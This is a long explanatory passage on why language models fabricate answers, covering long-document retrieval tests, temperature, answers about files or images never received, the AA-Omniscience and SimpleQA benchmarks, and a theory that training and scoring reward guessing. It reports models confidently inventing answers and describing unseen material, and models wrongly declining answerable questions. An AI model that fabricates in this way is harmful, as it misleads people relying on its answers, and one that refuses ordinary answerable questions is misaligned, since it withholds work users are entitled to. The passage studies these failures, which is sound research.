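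Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, a company that sells AI systems to businesses. The company didn't make any of the models in the test, but it may benefit if businesses conclude that choosing a model takes expert help. AI tools drafted most of the paper and made its tables, which people then reviewed. Some small inconsistencies remain, such as GLM 4.5's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting, which is 1.88% in one table and 1.29% in another. These don't affect the main results, where the differences between models are many times larger.

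### Finding facts and refusing to invent them

A model that is good at finding facts can still fabricate answers when a fact is missing. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, answered 90% of the single-document questions correctly but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable ones (49.5% at its best setting). GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly and fabricated answers to only 3% of the unanswerable ones, a difference that a test without unanswerable questions would not have shown.

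Roig concludes that finding facts and avoiding fabrication are separate abilities, and a model can clearly have one without the other. But the two are related, since the seven models that fabricated least at this length all found more than 90% of the facts.

Training seems to matter more than size. The middle of the three Llama 3.1 models fabricated more than the smallest. The original Qwen3 4B fabricated answers to 57% of the unanswerable questions, while the July 2025 version of the same size fabricated answers to 25%. But newer versions aren't always better. GLM 4.7 fabricated far more than GLM 4.5 at 32,000 tokens.

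Roig's test didn't include closed models such as GPT or Claude, which can't be downloaded. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) tested several closed models from 2025 on short texts about invented companies and products. They wrote 54 questions, each with supporting passages mixed in among irrelevant ones, then made unanswerable versions by removing the supporting passages. Because the wording of each question stays the same, any difference between a model's two sets of responses must come from the evidence. Another six questions had contradictory or incomplete evidence.

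In the English version, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 responded correctly to 97% of the 60 unanswerable questions, the best result of any model, but it also declined to answer 20 of the 54 answerable ones (37%). GPT-5 responded correctly to two fewer of the unanswerable questions (93%) but wrongly declined only 5 of the answerable ones. In the Japanese version, Claude declined only 15% of the answerable questions, so how often it wrongly declines depends partly on language.

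### Why temperature zero isn't always safest

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a token other than the most probable one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1. At 0.4, the model raises each probability to the power of 1/0.4 and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which makes the split about 73% to 27%. At zero, it always picks the more probable token, so the same question nearly always gets the same answer. Developers often choose zero for factual work because they expect less randomness to mean fewer errors.

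Roig compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, text length and hardware. Zero gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them and the least fabrication in 42. If temperature made no difference, zero would come first in only about 22, and it probably had the least fabrication more often than any other single temperature. Roig takes the fabrication result to mean that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models, but this counts the three higher temperatures together against zero. The differences were also small, with about two points of accuracy separating a typical model's best temperature from its worst at 32,000 tokens.

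A better reason to avoid a temperature of zero on long texts is that the model can get stuck repeating itself. At 128,000 tokens, 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers ran on until they hit the length limit at a temperature of zero, compared with 2% at a temperature of 1. Roig's explanation is that a repeated phrase can become its own most probable continuation, so a model that always picks the most probable token keeps repeating it. With 200,000 tokens of text, GLM 4.7 got stuck 48 times as often at zero as at 1, but the rates were low, at 2.59% and 0.05% of answers respectively.

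Endless answers are easy to notice, but preventing them can make a model less accurate. In the 2025 tests, raising GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 on the longest text cut endless answers from 184 to 4, but accuracy fell from 37% to 27%. Roig suggests 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise for business use. Developers can test temperatures on their own documents, but chat app users usually can't change the setting.

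### Why longer texts are harder

Early research on long texts mainly studied how a fact's position affected models' ability to use it. The classic test hid an odd sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and asked the model for it. Roig points out in a review of this work that the needle is easy to find because it doesn't belong. *Lost in the Middle*, a paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, showed that models had trouble using facts from the middle of a long text. RULER, a 2024 test, added tasks such as following a chain of links and combining facts, and many models advertised as handling 32,000 tokens did badly at that length. The best open models now do well at that length. GLM 4.5 answered 97% of all RIKER questions correctly at 32,000 tokens and 87% at 128,000.

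Models also make mistakes when the text is short, so position can't be the whole problem. For each question, Itai and colleagues gave the models at least eight passages of about 500 tokens, or some 4,000 tokens in all, and shuffled them so that no position had an advantage. GPT-5 had the best overall score, 87%. The irrelevant passages contained words from the question, and many errors came from passages that looked alike. For example, one question required the prices of meeting rooms at three companies. Only one company's price list had a note that affected the price, and the model gave that company's basic fee without applying the note. The basic fee was correct for the other two companies.

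A longer document contains more passages that a model could mistake for the right one. RIKER's 2025 test had 10 leases in its shortest text and 60 in its longest, all from the same templates. A model answering a question about one lease could therefore confuse it with 9 similar leases in the shortest text and 59 in the longest. Real reports have the same problem when they repeat a table for every district or every year.

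The right passage is harder to recognise when its wording differs from the question's. In one of Itai and colleagues' examples, a rule bans electronic devices from a room, and the question is whether wireless earphones are allowed. The model has to work out that the rule covers earphones, although it doesn't mention them. GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 got 90% of the English questions of this general type right. Smaller models more often missed a link or declined to answer when a question and its evidence had no obvious words in common. However, the models had only a few passages to consider, and a long document has many more places where they can miss the connection.

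Length lowers accuracy most when the answer combines many facts. In Roig's 2025 tests, Qwen3 Next 80B got 91% of the single-document questions right at 32,000 tokens and 89% at 200,000. On questions that combined documents, its score fell from 93% to 60%. Some of that drop comes from the larger task, and would occur even if the model read every page as accurately as before. If a model has a 99% chance of reading each lease correctly, and its errors are independent, it has a 90% chance of getting the total rent of 10 leases right (0.99 to the power of 10). With 60 leases, the chance is 55%.

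Models can do worse when a document is split up. When Itai and colleagues divided large tables between passages and shuffled them, nearly all the models failed to extract the data, even though every piece included the table's headings. The models often replied that they couldn't answer. RAG software can split the engineer's inspection tables in the same way.

Itai and colleagues' results are too coarse to rank the leading models. Their test had only 54 answerable questions, so each is worth nearly two percentage points, and GPT-4.1 graded all the answers, including its own. *XL-DocBench* is better evidence of how newer closed models handle long texts. In that test too, every model that read a document in one pass did worse on longer documents.

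### When the file never reaches the model

If the engineer's upload fails, the model may answer the questions anyway. *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay that Claude wrote for Pascal Hetzscholdt's newsletter, lists other reasons a document may not fully reach the model. A PDF may be a scan with no extractable text, a link may lead to a login page, or the system may cut the file off at a token limit. Often neither the model nor the user gets an error message.

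OpenAI runs a similar test with CharXiv, a set of questions about figures in scientific papers. It deletes the images and measures how often the model answers as if it could see them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reported that o3 did this 87% of the time and GPT-5's reasoning version 9% of the time. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks with important content missing, rewarding it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

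Later models did worse. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) reported results for prompts with strict rules about the form of the answer and for prompts with looser rules.

| Model (reasoning version) | Strict rules | Looser rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3% | 34.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 54.0% |

OpenAI's explanation is that some prompts demanded, for example, only a whole number, and GPT-5.2 followed that instruction instead of reporting that the image was missing. This fits the gap between 54% and 89%, but it doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the looser rules. The 9% for GPT-5 may not be comparable with these figures, because the earlier test didn't separate the two kinds of prompt. Even so, an improvement in one model doesn't guarantee the same behaviour in its successors.

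GPT-5.2 declined most of the unanswerable questions in *XL-DocBench*, so it wasn't careless about missing information in general. The tests differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model's caution depends heavily on what it receives and how the user asks. A user who asks for "just the number" leaves the model no way to report that the file is missing.

The text of an answer may not reveal that the model lacked the material it describes. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested models on questions about images without supplying the images, and found that they described the images anyway, in terms not noticeably different from their descriptions of real ones. According to The Decoder, the models kept up to 99% of their usual accuracy on medical tests without seeing any images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the public questions from a chest X-ray quiz, with the X-rays removed,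 and it outscored the leading models and radiologists. It had learned patterns in the questions, which would not help a patient.

A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model saw the file. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers to the same question with and without the file. A user can do the same by asking again in a new chat with nothing attached. If the model gives the same specific answer, it may have guessed the first time too. But it may instead have read the file and found the answer that general knowledge would suggest, so the comparison works best with a detail that nobody could guess, such as the date of an inspection at a particular pumping station.

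## Specialised questions answered from memory

When people ask a chatbot about a drug, a court case or a software function without attaching a document, the model may answer from memory. AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures how reliable such answers are in specialised fields.

The test began in November 2025 with 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics. The topics fall into six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain of science, engineering and mathematics. Each question has one short answer that few people outside the field would know. One asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). Another asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case (Faulkner County).

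According to the paper *AA-Omniscience*, GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative academic and industry sources, then revised or discarded the bad ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many correct answers, so the revised version asks for a Privy Council case from 2020. Artificial Analysis also tested every question on models from several companies to make sure the final set was difficult. The scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on easier questions, where the same models should make fewer mistakes. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the scores are also a poor guide to performance on subjects such as German building regulations.

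A judge model puts each answer into one of four classes: correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For the coke question, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that admits to not knowing but suggests two possible names counts as not attempted. The original marking instructions weren't entirely consistent, because "100.2 million" was correct for an answer of 100 million, but "28.1 million" was only partially correct for an answer of 28 million. This probably matters little, because partially correct answers are rare.

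Memory matters even for models that can search, because a model needs enough knowledge to search for the right thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a software question that uses the abbreviation MCP. A model that hasn't learned that MCP stands for Model Context Protocol may search for "Multi Client Persistence" instead.

### Two ways to reach the same score

The test's main result is a net score, originally called the Omniscience Index. It is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered incorrectly, so it runs from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis also publishes each model's accuracy and "hallucination rate" (wrong answers as a share of responses that weren't fully correct). Two steps connect the three figures:

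- Wrong answers = (100% − accuracy) × hallucination rate
- Net score = accuracy − wrong answers

For example, a model with 65.5% accuracy and a 50.3% hallucination rate gets 17.4% of the questions wrong (34.5% × 0.503), for a net score of 48.1. A model with 48.3% accuracy and a 4.3% hallucination rate gets 2.2% wrong (51.7% × 0.043), for a net score of 46.1.

These examples fit two current models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The table compares them with two others on version 1.1 of the test, which came out in October 2026. Some of the figures come from Artificial Analysis, and the rest follow from the two steps above. Argon's accuracy is an estimate based on its hallucination rate of 4% and its net score, which is outside the top three. With those results, it can't have got much more than 48% of the questions right.

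| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

(Rounding makes the first row add up to 101%.)

Opus 5.5 and Argon are only two points apart in net score, but the engineer would find them very different to work with. On 100 questions of this kind, Opus would give about 17 more right answers than Argon and 15 more wrong ones. Leaving aside partially correct answers, about one in five of Opus's answers would be wrong, compared with one in 23 of Argon's. The engineer would have to check all 83 of Opus's answers to find the 17 wrong ones. Argon would leave about half the questions unanswered, but the engineer would know which ones to look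 up. Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score after rounding, although Fable gives about ten times as many wrong answers.

The net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight, which suits few real tasks. The *AA-Omniscience* paper suggests that a later version could subtract only half a point for each wrong answer. Opus would then beat Argon by 57 to 47. Subtracting three points would put Argon ahead by 42 to 13. The two models tie at a penalty of about 1.14 points, so Argon is the better choice for anyone who thinks a wrong answer does even slightly more harm than a right answer does good. That probably includes most people who use the answers without checking them. Someone who wants leads and will look up every one may still prefer Opus.

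The hallucination rate alone is an even worse guide. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of 26% and GPT-5 a rate of 81%, but when Haiku did answer, its answers were no more reliable. Haiku got only 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong, while GPT-5 got 39% right and about 49% wrong. So 58% of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with 56% of GPT-5's. Haiku gave far fewer wrong answers in total because it declined more questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%, which a model can reach simply by declining almost everything.

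### From 4.8 to 54 in a year

When the test began, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero, which is what a program would get by declining every question. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly.

Scores have risen quickly since then, partly because models answer more questions correctly and partly because some of them guess less. Two Google models show the effect of guessing less most clearly. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, although The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it had a hallucination rate of 88%. In early 2026, Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 56% and a net score of 16. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an accuracy of 55% but a net score of 33, because it got only about 22% of the questions wrong, compared with about 40% for Gemini 3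 Pro. That spring, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, but a net score of only 20, because it got about 37% of the questions wrong.

The next leader, Claude Fable 5, scored 40 in June 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy. Among models with public weights, larger ones tend to be more accurate but don't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Size appears to improve a model's recall of facts more than its ability to recognise which facts it lacks.

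Some later models answered more questions but also made more mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Opus 5 answered more often when it was unsure. This raised its hallucination rate by 14 points to 50%, but its net score still rose by 7 points. For Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, the gain from answering more questions equalled the loss from making more mistakes.

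| Model (September 2026) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22.0% | 43.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 23.8% | 43.4 |

The accuracies and hallucination rates come from Artificial Analysis (2026), and the other two columns are calculated from them. Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than Fable 5, and 1.8 more wrong ones. Its accuracy was the highest Artificial Analysis had measured, so an advertisement could truthfully call it the most knowledgeable model, but a user who relied on its answers would also have picked up more errors than with Fable 5.

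A model can make fewer mistakes without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while its accuracy was 4 points higher. The trade-off between avoiding errors and giving correct answers is clearest for one model with fixed knowledge. If ten of its answers are uncertain and four of those are right, giving all ten adds six errors, while withholding all ten loses four correct answers. A model with more knowledge, or one that is better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, can make fewer errors and also lose fewer correct answers.

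The latest leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 54 on version 1.1. The top three don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest flagship models from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the ranking may not reflect the strongest models available.

The 54 also isn't directly comparable with the earlier scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. Most models score lower as a result, though Fable 5.1 went from 43 to 46. The company also replaced the judge model in August 2026 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which may explain some of the rise in Fable 5's net score from 40 in June to 43 in September.

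These changes are small compared with the rise of about 50 points since 2025, so that improvement is real. But they matter when comparing models a few points apart, and so does the number of questions. With 3,000 questions, Opus 5.5's net score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so its two-point lead over Argon could easily be luck.

Anthropic's Fable 5 can pass a message to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when a safety filter flags the message. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of tasks across its main set of tests, mostly for scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. A scientist who chooses Fable for its high score may therefore get some answers from Opus 4.8.

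### Differences between fields

The best model overall may not be the best in a particular field. In November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller model, came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. These models are now out of date, so the rankings are no help in choosing one today.

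Scores for narrow subjects are much less certain than the overall score. Version 1.1 has about 71 questions per topic on average, so a model with 50% accuracy has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. A lawyer comparing two models on one branch of law would need to see a very large gap to tell which is better. The published sample is smaller than the full set, with 600 questions in the original version, and the paper advises against using it to compare models by domain or topic.

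### How instructions change the result

AA-Omniscience instructs models to admit when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Many models in 2025 did not follow this instruction well. For 81% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of admitting it didn't know.

The instructions for SimpleQA Verified now call for the opposite. The test has 1,000 short questions on general subjects, such as politics, art and sport, so it doesn't test specialist knowledge. Google built it from an earlier OpenAI test by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. Epoch AI, a research group, runs its own version and reports the percentage of questions each model gets right.

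Until August 2026, Epoch AI gave models only the question. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that they varied enormously in how often they declined to answer:

| Model | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2% |

Haiku could not have scored more than 18%, however much it knew. Its score was low partly because it was cautious, and a reader who saw only the percentage of correct answers might have assumed that it was simply ignorant. (A test that counts only correct answers also rewards guessing, which may influence how companies train their models.)

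On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for the model's single best guess. It chose the wording after testing nine instructions, and the question alone, on 12 models. The models it retested had declined an average of 15% of questions before the change, and declined under 1% after it. Epoch AI withdrew the old scores because they mixed a model's knowledge with its tendency to guess.

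The new scores are better for comparing what models know, but they no longer measure whether a model will admit that it doesn't know something. For that, a user needs a test like AA-Omniscience. The two tests also suggest that making a model guess is easier than stopping it. A short request for guesses removed nearly all refusals, whereas many models kept guessing despite AA-Omniscience's instruction not to. This comparison is rough, since the tests use different questions and Artificial Analysis hasn't published results without that instruction.

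### Obscure facts and invented ones

An experiment by Fan and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the HALLUHARD test, suggests that asking a chatbot about something that doesn't exist, such as an imaginary protein or mountain, is the wrong way to decide whether to trust it. This is a common test, and a chatbot passes if it refuses to describe the imaginary thing.

The researchers wrote 350 short questions about art, research papers, history, geography and science. In art and research, they wrote 50 questions about real but obscure items and 50 about invented ones, using the same templates for both. The obscure items were works by lesser-known artists shown in local galleries, and papers with fewer than 50 citations. One question asked for the identifier of a real paper on blood plasma donors that had been cited six times. Another asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic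 Metamaterials", a paper that doesn't exist. The questions in the other three fields were about invented or extremely obscure things.

In both art and research, the models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and gave more wrong answers when it was real but obscure. The field seemed to make little difference. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item has left no consistent trace in a model's training data, so the model can recognise it as unfamiliar. A real but obscure item may have appeared a few times, which can be enough for the model to recognise the name but not to learn the details, so it guesses. The researchers point to an earlier test, HalluLens, in which models could also often identify things that didn't exist.

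The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Nobody examined the models' training data, and the comparison used 200 questions in two fields. The invented items may also have been too easy to spot. "Mount Everbriar", from one of the geography questions, sounds fictional. Real users make more convincing mistakes, such as getting a case name slightly wrong or crediting a paper to another researcher in the same field. Models may decline less often when an invented item looks ordinary.

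HALLUHARD also found that GPT-5 made more errors on programming questions about less common languages. Without extended reasoning or web search, its replies contained a non-existent package, import or function call 29% of the time for Python, 62% for Elixir and 63% for Scala. The software was real in all three cases, but GPT-5 had probably seen far fewer examples of Elixir and Scala.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, affected models differently. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with it, especially on obscure items, but Fan and colleagues saw the opposite trend in DeepSeek's models. The models also declined much more often on these short questions than when they wrote long answers. A low error rate on a quiz may therefore understate how often a model gets specialist details wrong in a long report written from memory.

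Most specialised material covers real things that are seldom written about. A minor clause in a building code, an unreported judgment or the dose used in one small trial may appear in only a handful of documents, and models seem most likely to guess about such details. A better test for the engineer is to ask about real embankments and pumping stations whose details the engineer already knows, and to count wrong answers separately from those the model declines to give. The engineer would learn little from asking about an imaginary dam.

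## Why models invent answers and references

Many models guess when they lack a fact instead of declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, prove that the early stage of training produces false statements even when the training text contains none. They also argue that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing. The revised version, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on scoring.

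### How early training produces false statements

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict an enormous collection of text, and the result is a base model. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The proof is about base models, and the argument has four premises:

1. A base model's task is to imitate its training text, so it should produce each kind of statement about as often as the text does.
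2. The training text contains no false statements. (Real text contains many, which should only make matters worse.)
3. Some facts follow no pattern. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's.
4. The base model is roughly calibrated. Here this means that the statements to which it gives a high probability make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. The gap between the two shares is called δ.

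There is some justification for the fourth premise. If a base model produced its high-probability statements too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training should correct the error. OpenAI's measurements showed that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training.

Kalai and colleagues then compare writing with marking. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training distribution and half of them errors picked at random. The base model sorts the pile by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. Its sorting mistakes set a minimum for the errors it makes when it writes:

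error rate ≥ 2 × share of the pile sorted wrongly − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The factor of 2 comes from the make-up of the pile. The model accepts an error only if it gives that error a probability above 1/E, but each error makes up 1/(2E) of the pile. The model therefore writes that error at least twice as often as it appears in the pile.

Now suppose the model rejects true statements that make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the pile. If the model is calibrated, about 20% of its output must also be low-probability statements. At most V of these are true, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so together the true ones account for at most V/E of the output. That share is small because few of the possible statements are true. The rest of the 20% is false.

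A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones (V/E) is about 0.5%. A perfectly calibrated base model that misclassified 10% of a mix of valid and wrong answers would therefore answer wrongly at least 19.5% of the time.

### Facts that appear only once

Sorting mistakes are hard to measure for a whole training collection, but in one special case the minimum depends on how many facts appear only once, which researchers can count. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is of a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in a training collection are about people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same sources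 would be about people whose birthdays aren't in the collection.

For random facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose question appears only once, N is the number of training statements, and E is now the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If s is 20%, E is 364 and calibration is perfect, the result depends heavily on N.

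| Training statements (N) | Deduction for sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9 points | none (the formula gives less than zero) |
| 10 million | 4.2 points | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 0.5 points | 18.9% |

For very large collections, this means roughly that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The once-seen facts serve only to estimate how many people the model has never read about. A base model could remember every birthday it had read, including those it saw only once, and still reach this error rate because of its errors about those people.

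The result is no use for country capitals, which all appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong. It matters more for engineers, because some of the facts they need may appear only once. Kalai and colleagues mention the notes of town meetings as a likely source of such facts, and those notes may be almost the only description of a town's flood defences.

The mathematics is proved, but it describes a simplified setting. The original version, Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), left out questions and the option of declining to answer. *Innovation* (2026) notes that it also counts a statement as true only if the statement belongs to the source of the training text. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was correct.

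Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, first tested the relationship on models small enough to control completely. They trained simple word-pair models on 10,000 film records at a time, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. By changing how often records repeated, they varied the once-seen share from 0% to 100%. As it rose, the proportion of generated records that were false rose in a nearly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. Calibration also got worse, which is how the error rate could stay below the once-seen share without breaking the rule. When they further trained existing large language models on biographical text, a higher once-seen share again went with more false statements.

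The researchers also made calibration worse on purpose by repeating some examples in this further training. Repeating as little as 5% of them cut the language models' false statements by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. This fits the formula, in which a larger δ lowers the minimum error rate. It is good evidence for the relationship, although the two researchers who proved the original rule also reviewed the paper. The word-pair results are weaker evidence about large models than these tests are, because a word-pair model chooses each entry by looking only at the one before it. It can therefore join half of one true record to half of another, a mistake that a large model is much better equipped to avoid.

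The rule also assumes that nothing marks out an unseen statement as likely to be true, but in science a pattern often does. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained open-weight models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, then checked the proposals against results published after the models' training. Models whose training data had a larger once-seen share made more correct discoveries. They also prove that the number of false statements per discovery depends on how plausible the candidates are. If each candidate has a 10% chance of being true, a model produces nine false statements for every discovery, and at 50% it produces one. The tendency that leads a model to invent a birthday can therefore help it make discoveries where there is a pattern to follow.

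### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a 1% chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

With a penalty for wrong answers, guessing is no longer always better than abstaining. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points and an abstention scores zero, an answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t). This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this formula to an answer that is 80% likely to be right.

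| Confidence needed (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.) The net score in AA-Omniscience uses the second row, so it rewards a model for answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

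If a test does not penalise wrong answers, a model will score higher on average by guessing than by abstaining. How far this explains the behaviour of real models is an empirical question. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's small model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini, another small OpenAI model, got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and left the rest unanswered. Ranking them by accuracy alone puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When the instructions asked for a best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so it had been right to leave most of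 those questions unanswered.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the work, Vempala called it "entirely theoretical". The experiment in the *Nature* version provides some of the missing empirical evidence. Kalai and colleagues had each of four models answer every SimpleQA question twice, then asked that model whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the system abstained. The percentages of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores.

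| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check reduced GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its right answers by 7. Most users would welcome that, but a developer trying to maximise accuracy would reject the check because it lowered every model's accuracy.

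The researchers propose stating the scoring rule in the question, so that both the model's decision to guess and the check can adapt to it. When the question stated that errors carried no penalty, the system used its two attempts to pick the better answer instead of abstaining, and accuracy rose by one or two points. When it stated that an error lost one point, the check also raised every model's score. With the rule stated, a developer no longer has to accept a lower score to reduce errors.

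The models were still poor at judging when to decline a question. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that declined every question would have beaten them. Telling a model the penalty for an error is not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

The experiment shows that the choice of scoring rule can change which system looks best. It doesn't show that leaderboards caused the guessing, because it didn't compare the same model trained under different rules. On training, Fan and colleagues cite Song and colleagues (2025), who warn that reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers, can make it less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues rewarded models for the accuracy of their stated confidence as well as for correct answers. This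 substantially improved calibration without reducing accuracy. OpenAI's success in training GPT-5 to admit that an image was missing also suggests that training can reduce guessing, though GPT-5.2's relapse suggests that the improvement doesn't always last.

### Objections to the argument

The minimum error rate applies to base models, but the assistants people use have been trained further. This post-training changes a model's probabilities, and GPT-4 was less well calibrated after it, so the minimum has little force for assistants. Kalai and colleagues accept this, and say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database, did sums on a calculator and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The proof therefore explains how hallucinations originate, but doesn't show that they must persist in an assistant.

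Leaderboards may also get too much of the blame. Companies sell assistants to people who want answers, and an assistant that often declines questions it could have answered, as Claude Sonnet 4 did in LIT-RAGBench, is annoying to use. If users prefer a confident guess, companies have a reason to keep models guessing even if every test is reformed. The stated-penalty proposal partly addresses this, because a model that adjusts to the stakes can guess freely at an acronym but give the load limit of a lift only when it is confident. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. How much users' preferences matter compared with test scores is still conjecture.

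A third doubt is that a model with search can look up a birthday it never read in training, which makes the once-seen rule much less relevant. The incentive to guess remains, because the scoring argument holds for any system that answers questions. If a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores better on average than abstaining. Search also can't help when the model misreads what it has found, as the systems in the RAND test did.

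### Why references are easy to get wrong

Kalai and colleagues think the once-seen rule should apply to few references, even though each is a unique combination of names, title, year and journal. People publish work to get it noticed, so a paper's details tend to appear many times, on its author's web page, in databases and in other papers' bibliographies. Yet invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination.

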